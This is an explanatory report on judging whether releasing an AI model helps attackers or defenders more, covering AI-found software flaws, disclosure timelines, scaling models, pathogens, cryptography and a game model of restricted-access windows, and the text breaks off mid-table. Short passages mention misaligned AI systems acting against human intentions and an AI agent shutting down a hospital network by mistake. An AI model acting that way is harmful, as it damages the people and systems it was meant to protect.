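# Assessing the offence-defence balance of AI models before release

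## What does it mean for an AI model to favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend in a given field, such as computer security. The idea comes from the study of war. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence because many abilities of an advanced AI model can help both people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. A company that has trained such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom and when. Assessing the balance before release means estimating which side that decision would help more.

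Software security offers the clearest case. Suppose an AI model finds a mistake in the code of a popular program that would let a stranger take over any computer running it. The same finding would help a criminal break into those computers and help the program's maker fix the mistake.

Something close to this happened in October 2026 with PHP, an open-source programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Both flaws allowed remote code execution (RCE), according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), which means an attacker could run commands on somebody else's server.

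*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That may well be right, but the response took two months. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Mass attacks followed shortly after the fixes, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. So defenders had a long lead in knowing about the flaws, but had lost much of it by the time they could act.

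### How a software flaw gets fixed

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Protecting users from it takes several steps, carried out by different people. Someone finds the flaw, confirms that it is real and tells the maker. The maker's programmers write and test a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Once the maker releases the patch, everyone who runs the software has to install it to be protected.

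Software like PHP has extra layers because other companies package it and build on it. After the PHP episode, OpenAI proposed a five-stage procedure for such cases, which Zorz summarises. Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around the fix. Affected organisations then get early notice so that they can adapt the fix to older versions or write filters against the attack. Responders bring in governments, notify more operators, and keep helping after the patch is released. Notifying more organisations gives more defenders time to prepare, but it also creates more places from which details of the bug can leak.

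The finder also has to decide when to tell the public. Under the usual norm, coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The deadline exists because makers used to be slow to fix flaws. Google's vulnerability-hunting team, Project Zero, adopted one because it was concerned that patches were taking too long to reach users, and the results were good. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws fixed within 90 days, 238 more fixed within a 14-day grace period, and 60 disclosed with no patch available. From 2021 the team added 30 days after the 90 to give users time to install patches before the details came out. For flaws already under attack, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cut the 90 days to seven.

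AI has undermined the reasoning behind those numbers. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) rejects two old assumptions, that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. If one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too. Installing patches has also become more urgent. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work backwards to the flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), written for Project Zero, Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model. She calls the time between a fix's release and the user installing it the "patch gap". Secrecy before the patch also offers less protection than it did. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes a writer whose AI agents found a flaw after he gave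 them only a rough idea of what it concerned.

Both organisations have responded by giving software makers less time to patch a flaw before its details are published. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. If a maker misses the deadline, attackers get the details of an unpatched flaw. Software makers raised this concern with Project Zero, so the schedule Silvanovich describes is gradual. AI can speed up writing a patch much more easily than installing it in places such as hospitals, and Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

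### From armies to models

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the offence-defence balance in 1978. He argued that when attacking is easier than defending, states have more to fear from their neighbours and more reason to strike first, even if none of them wants a war. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that Jervis had two things in mind: how much an attacker's spending achieves compared with a defender's, and how much a side gains by moving first. Later writers mostly kept the comparison of spending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, for instance, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio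 is 3:1, which favours the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the looser wording "relative ease" so that the concept can cover cyberattacks and other conflicts where nobody captures territory. They add that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. "AI favours the attacker" is therefore too vague to check. A checkable version would be "This model makes it easier for criminal gangs to break into hospitals that patch once a month".

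Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) then applied the concept to knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, partly in reaction to the argument over OpenAI's release of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of this text generator for fear of misuse, and described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe define the balance of an item of knowledge as the relative benefit it gives to attackers and defenders in some existing context. A centrifuge design helps someone enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a bunker, whereas news of a software flaw is often just what the defender needs. They thought researchers had adopted the habits of software security too quickly, because people's tendency to trust a familiar voice on the telephone can't be patched like software.

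Unlike a published report of a single flaw, a model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones, even in programs its developer has never heard of. The developer can also control who uses the model, at least for a while, more than a researcher can control who uses a published finding. This control makes the value of moving first relevant again, a part of Jervis's idea that later writers had set aside. Defenders have a head start if they get the model before attackers have anything like it.

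### Capability, balance and shift

People arguing about whether to release a model often conflate how dangerous its capabilities are, whether attackers or defenders are ahead today, and how the release would change that. An invented example shows that knowing one of these may not be enough to infer the others.

Suppose every hospital in a country runs the same records program, which contains 100 flaws. Attackers have privately found 20 of them, and the program's maker knows of none. A developer then trains a model that can find 90 of the 100, including 18 of the attackers' 20. If only attackers had this model, they could exploit 92 flaws. Instead, the developer gives it to the maker first, and releases it to everyone only after the maker has patched all 90 flaws and the hospitals have installed the patches. Attackers who run the model on the program then find nothing new, and only two of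 their original 20 flaws still work.

A second developer has a much weaker model, which cannot find new flaws but can read a patch and write an attack on computers that lack it. Skilled attackers already do this by hand in 20 days, and the hospitals take 30 days to install a patch, so each patch leaves them open to attack for 10 days. With the model, attackers need only one day, and the exposure grows to 29 days. The software's maker gains nothing from the model because it wrote the patch and already knows the flaw.

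The first model would look far more alarming on any test of hacking ability, yet its release shifted the balance towards defence, while the weaker model's release shifted it towards attack. Attackers may still be ahead after the first model's release, because one of their two remaining flaws could be enough to get in. The improvement also depended on the order of events. If the first developer had opened its model to everyone on day one, attackers could have used any of the 92 flaws until the patches were in place.

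A real case resembles the first half of the example. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a flaw in its Firefox browser, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that several of them had been counting on the same flaw, though it does not prove it on its own.

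A decision about release should be based on how the model would shift the balance between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar argument. People have used "the balance" to mean relative cost, extent of damage, difficulty and several other things, and the paper concludes that even with a good definition, asking who is ahead is "probably not so useful", since the aim either way is to push the balance further towards defence. That seems right for policy, but an assessor still needs to know roughly where the balance stands today, because nobody can estimate a change without a starting point.

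### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

An ability is dual-use when it serves both harmful and protective ends. Finding software flaws is the standard example. Predicting how proteins fold is another, since it can help people develop both new medicines and harmful biological agents. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats advanced AI as generally neutral between attack and defence, with the outcome depending on how people develop, distribute and control it. It also notes that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. An assessor therefore has to judge a general-purpose model's balance separately for each field.

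Uplift is how much better a person or group does a task with the model than with what they could use otherwise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) offers a simple measure:

U = (performance of the human with AI) / (performance of the human alone)

An uplift of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Someone who could find no flaws before and finds one with the model has infinite uplift, while a professional team that goes from 40 flaws to 80 has an uplift of 2. The ratio alone does not show which change matters more for security. Uplift also depends on whether people working "alone" can use tools such as a search engine and last year's models.

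In AI safety, people mostly talk about uplift for those who would do harm, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the term is neutral and also covers beneficial gains. Judging the offence-defence balance requires measuring uplift for both attackers and defenders. Developers more often look for uplift to attackers, but finding that it is substantial is not enough to show which side the model favours.

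Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. In the hospital example, if attackers could already download a model that finds the same 90 flaws, releasing another one would add almost nothing to their abilities. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, and found that the research of the time could not establish how large that risk was. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with existing models and tools.

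If every developer compares its model with what rivals have released or are about to release, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem in scientific publishing, where researchers justify publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should disregard this excuse and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The marginal comparison still gives the right estimate of a single release's effect, but it is a poor guide to what developers should do collectively.

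### Ways to release a model

"Release" covers several quite different acts, and the same model can shift the balance differently under each. The main options, from most to least restrictive, are:

- Withheld: the developer keeps the model for its own use.
- Trusted access: only vetted users, usually defenders, get the model or a less restricted version of it, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Public access through the company's servers: anyone can use the model, but it stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests and close accounts.
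- Open weights: anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them.

A developer can also move from one option to the next over time, as the first developer in the hospital example did.

### What the judgement leaves out

An assessment of the offence-defence balance covers deliberate attacks and the defences against them, not a model's value to medicine, science or the economy. Shevlane and Dafoe state that their framework should be one input to a decision about publication and not the basis for it, because the general benefits of sharing a technology may outweigh a loss of security. A model that makes fraud somewhat easier and drug research much faster could be worth releasing.

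The offence-defence balance also leaves out some harms. People cause accidents with tools they meant to use well. Widespread use of a technology can put people out of work or destabilise relations between armed states, even if nobody uses it to attack. An AI system can also cause harm itself. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists malfunctions separately from malicious use, and defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Giving a model only to trusted defenders does little about that danger if the model misbehaves on the networks they are trying to protect.

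## What decides whether a release helps attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe listed factors for judging whether publishing a piece of research will do more to promote misuse or to prevent it. They had AI research in mind, including code and trained models, so most of the factors apply to releasing an AI model. The list includes no method for weighting or scoring the factors, so two people can agree on every factor and still reach different verdicts.

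### What attackers gain

A release helps an attacker only if the attacker would not have got the same ability anyway. Attackers may make the discovery themselves or hear of it from one another, so the effect of a release depends on who has the expertise and money. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the strongest attackers. In the debate about AI-written disinformation, for example, some states may well have had researchers who could build a text generator. Publishing one could still do harm, because many other groups had neither the researchers nor the computers.

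The attacker also has to be able to use what the developer releases. Someone who downloads attack code for a known software flaw may be able to run it without any further work. Someone who reads a paper on a virus still has most of the work to do, and needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. An AI model can help somewhat with that work, because users can keep asking about a step they don't understand.

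Work meant for defence can help attackers too. Anyone with a copy of a detector for AI-written text can keep rewriting a fake article until the detector no longer flags it. Researchers at the University of Washington saw a version of this problem with Grover, a model they built to generate fake news to study. When they used Grover's detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

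According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps attackers of moderate skill, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. They call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose a model finds flaws in banking software, but its user has to set up a test copy and weed out false alarms. A teenager who can do neither gains nothing. An intelligence agency with fifty specialists gains little, because it already knows most of the flaws. A gang with two decent programmers gains the most, because it can now make its own attacks instead of buying them from other criminals.

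The range of attackers who benefit depends on what the developer releases. Ready-made attack code helps even people with almost no skill. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even strong groups, since they would not have reached it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to the parts of an AI publication. The scientific idea helps groups that could almost have come up with it themselves, the code helps groups that could not have written it from the paper, and the trained weights help groups that could not have paid for the training.

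Models that carry out whole tasks by themselves probably extend the range of people who benefit to much less skilled users, because they supply skill that users used to need. An assessor who studies only novices or only experts could miss the group that gains most.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, gain only from what they can use and did not already have. A warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the defender does not know which ones matter, but little when a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody has thought of. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defender is sometimes a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably have had the insight anyway.

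The list for defenders is longer because knowing about a danger does not protect anyone until somebody works on a solution. Publication can bring in more people to help, but only where outsiders have something to contribute. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed in 2004 that open-source programmers learn a great deal from strangers who read their code, but that strangers can tell an army little about where it laid its mines.

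For a release to help defenders, an effective solution also has to exist. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Some attacks are so powerful that no defence can stop them. In other cases, detecting the attack may be enough to stop it, if detection is practical. A program that recognises cloned voices, for instance, might require a telephone company to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computing and tolerate false alarms about ordinary conversations.

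Finally, the solution has to reach the people it is meant to protect. The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely publish flaws.

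Defenders need all of these conditions to hold at once. If no vaccine can work against a virus, it doesn't matter how many laboratories are looking for one or how quickly clinics could deliver it. Averaging the factors into a single score would hide this.

### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was Shevlane and Dafoe's main case. OpenAI was concerned that people might use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Other researchers objected to the staged release, mostly with arguments from computer security. The Grover team published its code and data and gave the larger trained model to researchers who asked by email, then to everyone some months later. The team reasoned that malicious people could easily build such a model, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy doesn't provide security.

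Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, CTRL, he instead wrote that the models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

The arguments from computer security apply poorly to fake text, because people's habit of believing what they read cannot be patched. Some researchers proposed warning the public, but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true things. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not measure harm. Their conclusion also concerns attacks on people's habits and institutions, so it does not settle whether releasing a model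 whose main dangerous skill is finding software flaws would help attackers or defenders more.

The debate over GPT-2 also showed that a reassuring assessment can quickly go out of date. Some people thought the model was useless for propaganda because users could not easily steer what it wrote. The models CTRL and Grover soon made steering easier by accepting instructions such as the title of the article to write. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend considering the family of models likely to follow as well as the current model's weaknesses.

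### Does it matter that someone else will release it?

Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same, and that OpenAI's caution therefore achieved nothing. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also pointed out that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

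Shevlane and Dafoe accept half of this reasoning. They think an assessor should consider whether attackers could build the model themselves, but not how likely another researcher is to publish it, because their rule is to ask what the whole field should do.

A single developer that follows the rule may protect nobody if its rivals pay no attention. Suppose a rival will release an equally capable model next month, regardless of what anyone else does. Holding back then protects people for a month at most, and it may deprive defenders of the model for that month. A developer that ignored the rival would overestimate what its restraint achieves. The rule therefore makes most sense when developers can influence one another or when a government can bind them all.

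Shevlane and Dafoe go further and exclude the argument that a publication adds little to what is already in print. That is harder to defend, because a rival can still decide against a future release, but nobody can take back a model that attackers have already downloaded. It would be more sensible for the developer to include what is already available in the baseline, and to state separately which releases it expects from others and when. If those expected releases are the main reason for going ahead, that is an argument for a common rule for all developers.

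### When both sides get better at once

An AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders find more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe used a simple model to show why equal gains to each side may not cancel out.

Suppose a program contains N flaws. Over some period attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Defenders patch whatever they find. The number of zero-day flaws that attackers can expect to have left is then

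S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

This is the number of flaws attackers find, multiplied by the share that defenders missed. In the hospital example, attackers had 20 of 100 flaws and defenders patched 90, which gives 20 × 10/100 = 2. If both sides are equally good at finding flaws, a program with 100 flaws gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
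| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost everything they find. When both sides find most of the flaws, defenders have found nearly everything attackers could exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A new tool that takes both sides from 10 flaws to 50 helps attackers, while one that takes both from 50 to 90 helps defenders. A test that only counts the flaws a tool finds would show the same gain of 40 in both cases.

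The model can account for the common objection that an attacker needs only one flaw. If defenders have found D of N flaws, attackers have to find N/(N − D) to expect one usable flaw. With 100 flaws, that is 2 if defenders have found 50, 10 if they have found 90, and all 100 if they have found 99. Attackers still need only one usable flaw, but finding it takes much more work as defenders find more of them.

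The result depends on several assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for example, that the flaws one side finds are independent of the flaws the other finds. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. If each side found the same 10 flaws, attackers would have none left, instead of the nine they would have if the discoveries were independent. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so hunting for flaws does little for defence. The best study available when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote supported him without settling the question. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that automated tools might overlap more than people do, and the two firms that independently found the same PHP flaw in 2026 are at least one example of overlap.

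They also assume that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, programmers add them all the time, so defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. A third assumption is that flaws don't get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Relaxing this assumption changes the numbers but, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, not the basic pattern.

The model also counts only zero-day flaws, so a flaw no longer counts once defenders have found it. Including attacks on unpatched computers, as in the PHP case, would make the results worse for defenders at every level of skill.

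Defenders may also be unable to afford the search. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing each time someone uses it. To take invented figures, if a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, an organisation that runs 500 programs would have to spend $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick one and spend $10,000. The best tools could therefore favour attackers even if everyone can buy them. The problem would shrink if software makers searched each program once on behalf of all its users, or if the best models became cheap to run.

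The pattern doesn't hold in every field. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it where fully covering a weak point makes it safe, and where the defender can eventually cover every weak point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and half the missiles that get through hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten, so adding more on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

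Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, that the argument covers only cases where both sides do more of what they already do. New kinds of attack are harder to foresee. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defence, although armies already had both.

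### The society a model enters

Corsi and colleagues consider how a release affects society as a whole, whereas the scaling argument considers one attacker and one defender. They list six elements that shape the outcome. Five concern the model and its developer: what the model can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, and what safeguards it has. The sixth is the "sociotechnical context", meaning the laws, political tensions, public awareness and technical infrastructure of the place where people use the model.

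A model that can both produce disinformation and help detect it may do more harm in some countries than in others. In an unstable country shortly before an election, foreign governments have a strong motive to use the model to make fake videos and news. The same videos may do less harm in a country that requires platforms to label AI-generated content and enforces the rule. People with little technical knowledge or poor internet access may see AI-generated content but have no way to counter it.

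An assessment of a model's offence-defence balance holds only for a particular place and time, because a law or a well-funded patching programme can shift the balance without any change to the model. The developer often knows least about these conditions, because it can test its own model far more easily than it can find out how quickly hospitals in another country install updates.

Corsi and colleagues identify six elements an assessor should look at, but leave measuring them to future work. They also think attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. That is plausible, but they support it mainly with lessons from cybersecurity and the example of deepfakes. Treating society as a single party can also hide harm to some groups, since a release that makes large banks safer and small clinics less safe could look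 neutral overall.

### Software, pathogens and cryptography compared

The same factors give quite different answers in different fields.

| | Software flaws | Pathogens | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because others can find the same flaw | Some states might; most groups would not | Possibly, with an equally strong model |
| Can they use it? | Often at once, if they have working attack code | Only with a laboratory and practical skill | It depends on how severe the weakness is |
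| Does a defence exist? | Usually, in the form of a patch | Not for every pathogen | Yes, if other algorithms remain secure |
| How hard is the defence to spread? | Cheap to copy, slow to install | Slow to test, produce and deliver | Slow to switch, sometimes taking years |
| What do defenders most need to know? | Where the flaw is | How the pathogen works | Which algorithm to replace |

Shevlane and Dafoe considered software the field where disclosure helps defenders most. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. This assessment applies best to programs that update themselves, and less well to servers and hospital equipment.

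Withers concluded in September 2025 that AI had, on balance, helped defenders in cyberspace, because it let them monitor more systems and respond to attacks as they happened. But he thought this might reverse, partly because of the cost of running the best models and partly because AI could automate attacks from start to finish. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which he thought helped explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He was also concerned that unreliable AI agents would hurt defenders more than attackers, because a defender's agent might shut down a hospital network by mistake, while a criminal whose agent fails can try again. He thought decisions about research and release could shape the outcome, so neither side was bound to win. AI models have become much better at hacking since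 he wrote, so his conclusion fits 2025 better than today.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported more evidence of real attackers using AI. According to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-associated groups were using it to assist their cyber operations. This shows that attackers can put the models to use, which is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, but not that they gain more than defenders do.

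Pathogens are a much harder case for defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine after decades of research. Where no countermeasure exists, knowledge of how to make a pathogen has little defensive value. If researchers can develop a treatment within a reasonable time, the case for publication becomes stronger. Even then, someone has to test, manufacture and distribute the treatment while the disease keeps spreading. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their condition that defenders can eventually cover every weak point looks hard to meet when attackers can choose among many agents or alter one to escape a vaccine.

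The main protection against biological weapons is that most people cannot turn instructions into a working pathogen. An AI model that helps them do so weakens that protection. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help, but they acted because the possible harm was very large and the defences against it were uncertain.

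Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, falls somewhere between the two. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a small change to the code is unlikely to remove them, and users have to switch to other algorithms.

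The US standards agency NIST has already published those other algorithms as "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. According to the joint statement, they use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public.

Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes much longer than installing a patch. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, and any equipment that can't be updated. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's classified systems to start with these tasks. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines from several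 years away to the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and fewer specialists will probably need longer. Switching also doesn't protect old messages that somebody has already copied and may be able to decrypt later.

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors support this, because an attacker needs the method but a defender can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it. However, the methods may not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. This makes it more urgent to replace the algorithms, but it does not justify publishing the methods before that is done.

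It is harder to say whether they should also withhold the names of the affected algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says the public has been left to guess from fragments while the experts who know the details have, as he understands it, had to promise secrecy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without that information, people online claimed that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Naming the algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also tell every capable attacker where to look.

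Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers had nothing to break into, and cryptographers learned about a weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on it.

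On 30 November Anthropic also published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards. The company considered a practical break out of reach but, as Otto reports, was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' long-term security. These findings are unrelated to the secret ones, but they mean the replacement standards need continued testing by people who can read one another's results.

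The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. He made an exception if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. Defenders would then have nothing to switch to.

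## Can the balance be calculated?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts flaws but leaves out the time it takes to patch them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) built a model that includes this time and used it to calculate how long a company should restrict a new AI model to defenders.

### A race between patch and exploit

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision first and the others respond. The AI company moves first by choosing a window W, the number of weeks during which defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. W = 0 is an ordinary public release. The company can also impose an embargo, which keeps the new AI model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

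Attackers and defenders then race over one, two or three flaws that neither side knows about at the start. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw.

- Defenders find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- Attackers find the flaw, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and then attack, every week if they like. Once a patch is out, they can instead work backwards from the patch to an exploit without having found the flaw themselves.

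Shipping a patch always succeeds. Finding, writing and testing succeed with a fixed probability per week, κ, which depends on the AI model the side is using. A side that fails can try again the next week.

The share of computers that have the patch, Δt weeks after shipping, is

h = min(1, ρΔt)

with ρ about 0.11 per week, so everyone is protected after nine weeks. A week of attacks on a flaw costs defenders 1 if nobody has installed the patch, 0.5 if half have, and nothing once everybody has. The researchers solve the game from the end. They work out each side's best move in the last week, then in the week before, and so on back to the start.

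The company's payoff is

U = (defender welfare) − 0.05 × (weeks of delay)

Defender welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus 0.05 for each week defenders work on a flaw. A week of delay therefore costs the company a twentieth as much as a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw costs defenders. Landolt and colleagues chose both 0.05 figures themselves because no public data on such costs exist.

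The nine weeks come from an industry figure of 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector. The conversion looks too optimistic, because if people install a patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, the average wait is only four and a half weeks. For the average to be nine weeks, a steady rollout would have to take eighteen. On that reading, the model understates how long computers stay exposed, and correcting it would probably lengthen the best window.

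### The arithmetic for one flaw

The table gives the estimated weekly success rates for five AI models, and the average number of weeks each side needs if both use the same model. OpenAI made GPT-4o and o4-mini, and Anthropic made the other three.

| Model | Find flaw | Write exploit | Write patch | Test patch | Weeks to exploit | Weeks to shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
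| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview on both sides, this gives

attackers: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

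defenders: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

where the final 1 is the week it takes to ship. Attackers have their exploit about three weeks before the patch comes out. If they have only Opus 4.6, they need 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks, and the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit.

A rough calculation with these averages shows how much the head start matters. Without it, computers are fully exposed for 3.1 weeks and then, on average, half exposed for another nine, so the damage is equivalent to about 3.1 + 4.5 = 7.6 weeks of full exposure. With it, about a sixth of computers already have the patch when attackers begin, and the damage falls to about 3.1 weeks.

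However, a lucky attacker could finish much sooner than the average. At these rates, attackers with Mythos Preview have a 32 per cent chance of finishing an exploit within four weeks, and even with Opus 4.6 they have a 14 per cent chance. The rough calculation also leaves out attackers who start from the patch.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attackers' advantage to defenders having more steps to complete. Those extra steps matter, but they put attackers ahead only because AI improved faster at writing exploits than at patching. By the same calculation, defenders are faster with GPT-4o, taking 34.7 weeks against the attackers' 39.3, and slightly faster with o4-mini. Attackers lead only with Opus 4.5 and later models. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated rate for writing exploits rose 6.5-fold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose a little more than threefold.

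### What the model recommends

Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same AI model and upgraded them together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Both patches and exploits came sooner. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers still had Opus 4.6, defender welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

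For the release of Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 weeks if there was one flaw and 24 weeks if there were two. The 24-week window improved welfare by 3.48 compared with an immediate public release, with a delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2.

The researchers then checked whether errors in the success rates could change the answer. For each of four successive releases, they drew 150 random sets of rates around the estimates and solved the one-flaw version of the game again.

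| New model (previous one) | Draws in which a head start was best | Median window, weeks | Average welfare gain | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 | 4.06 | 41% |
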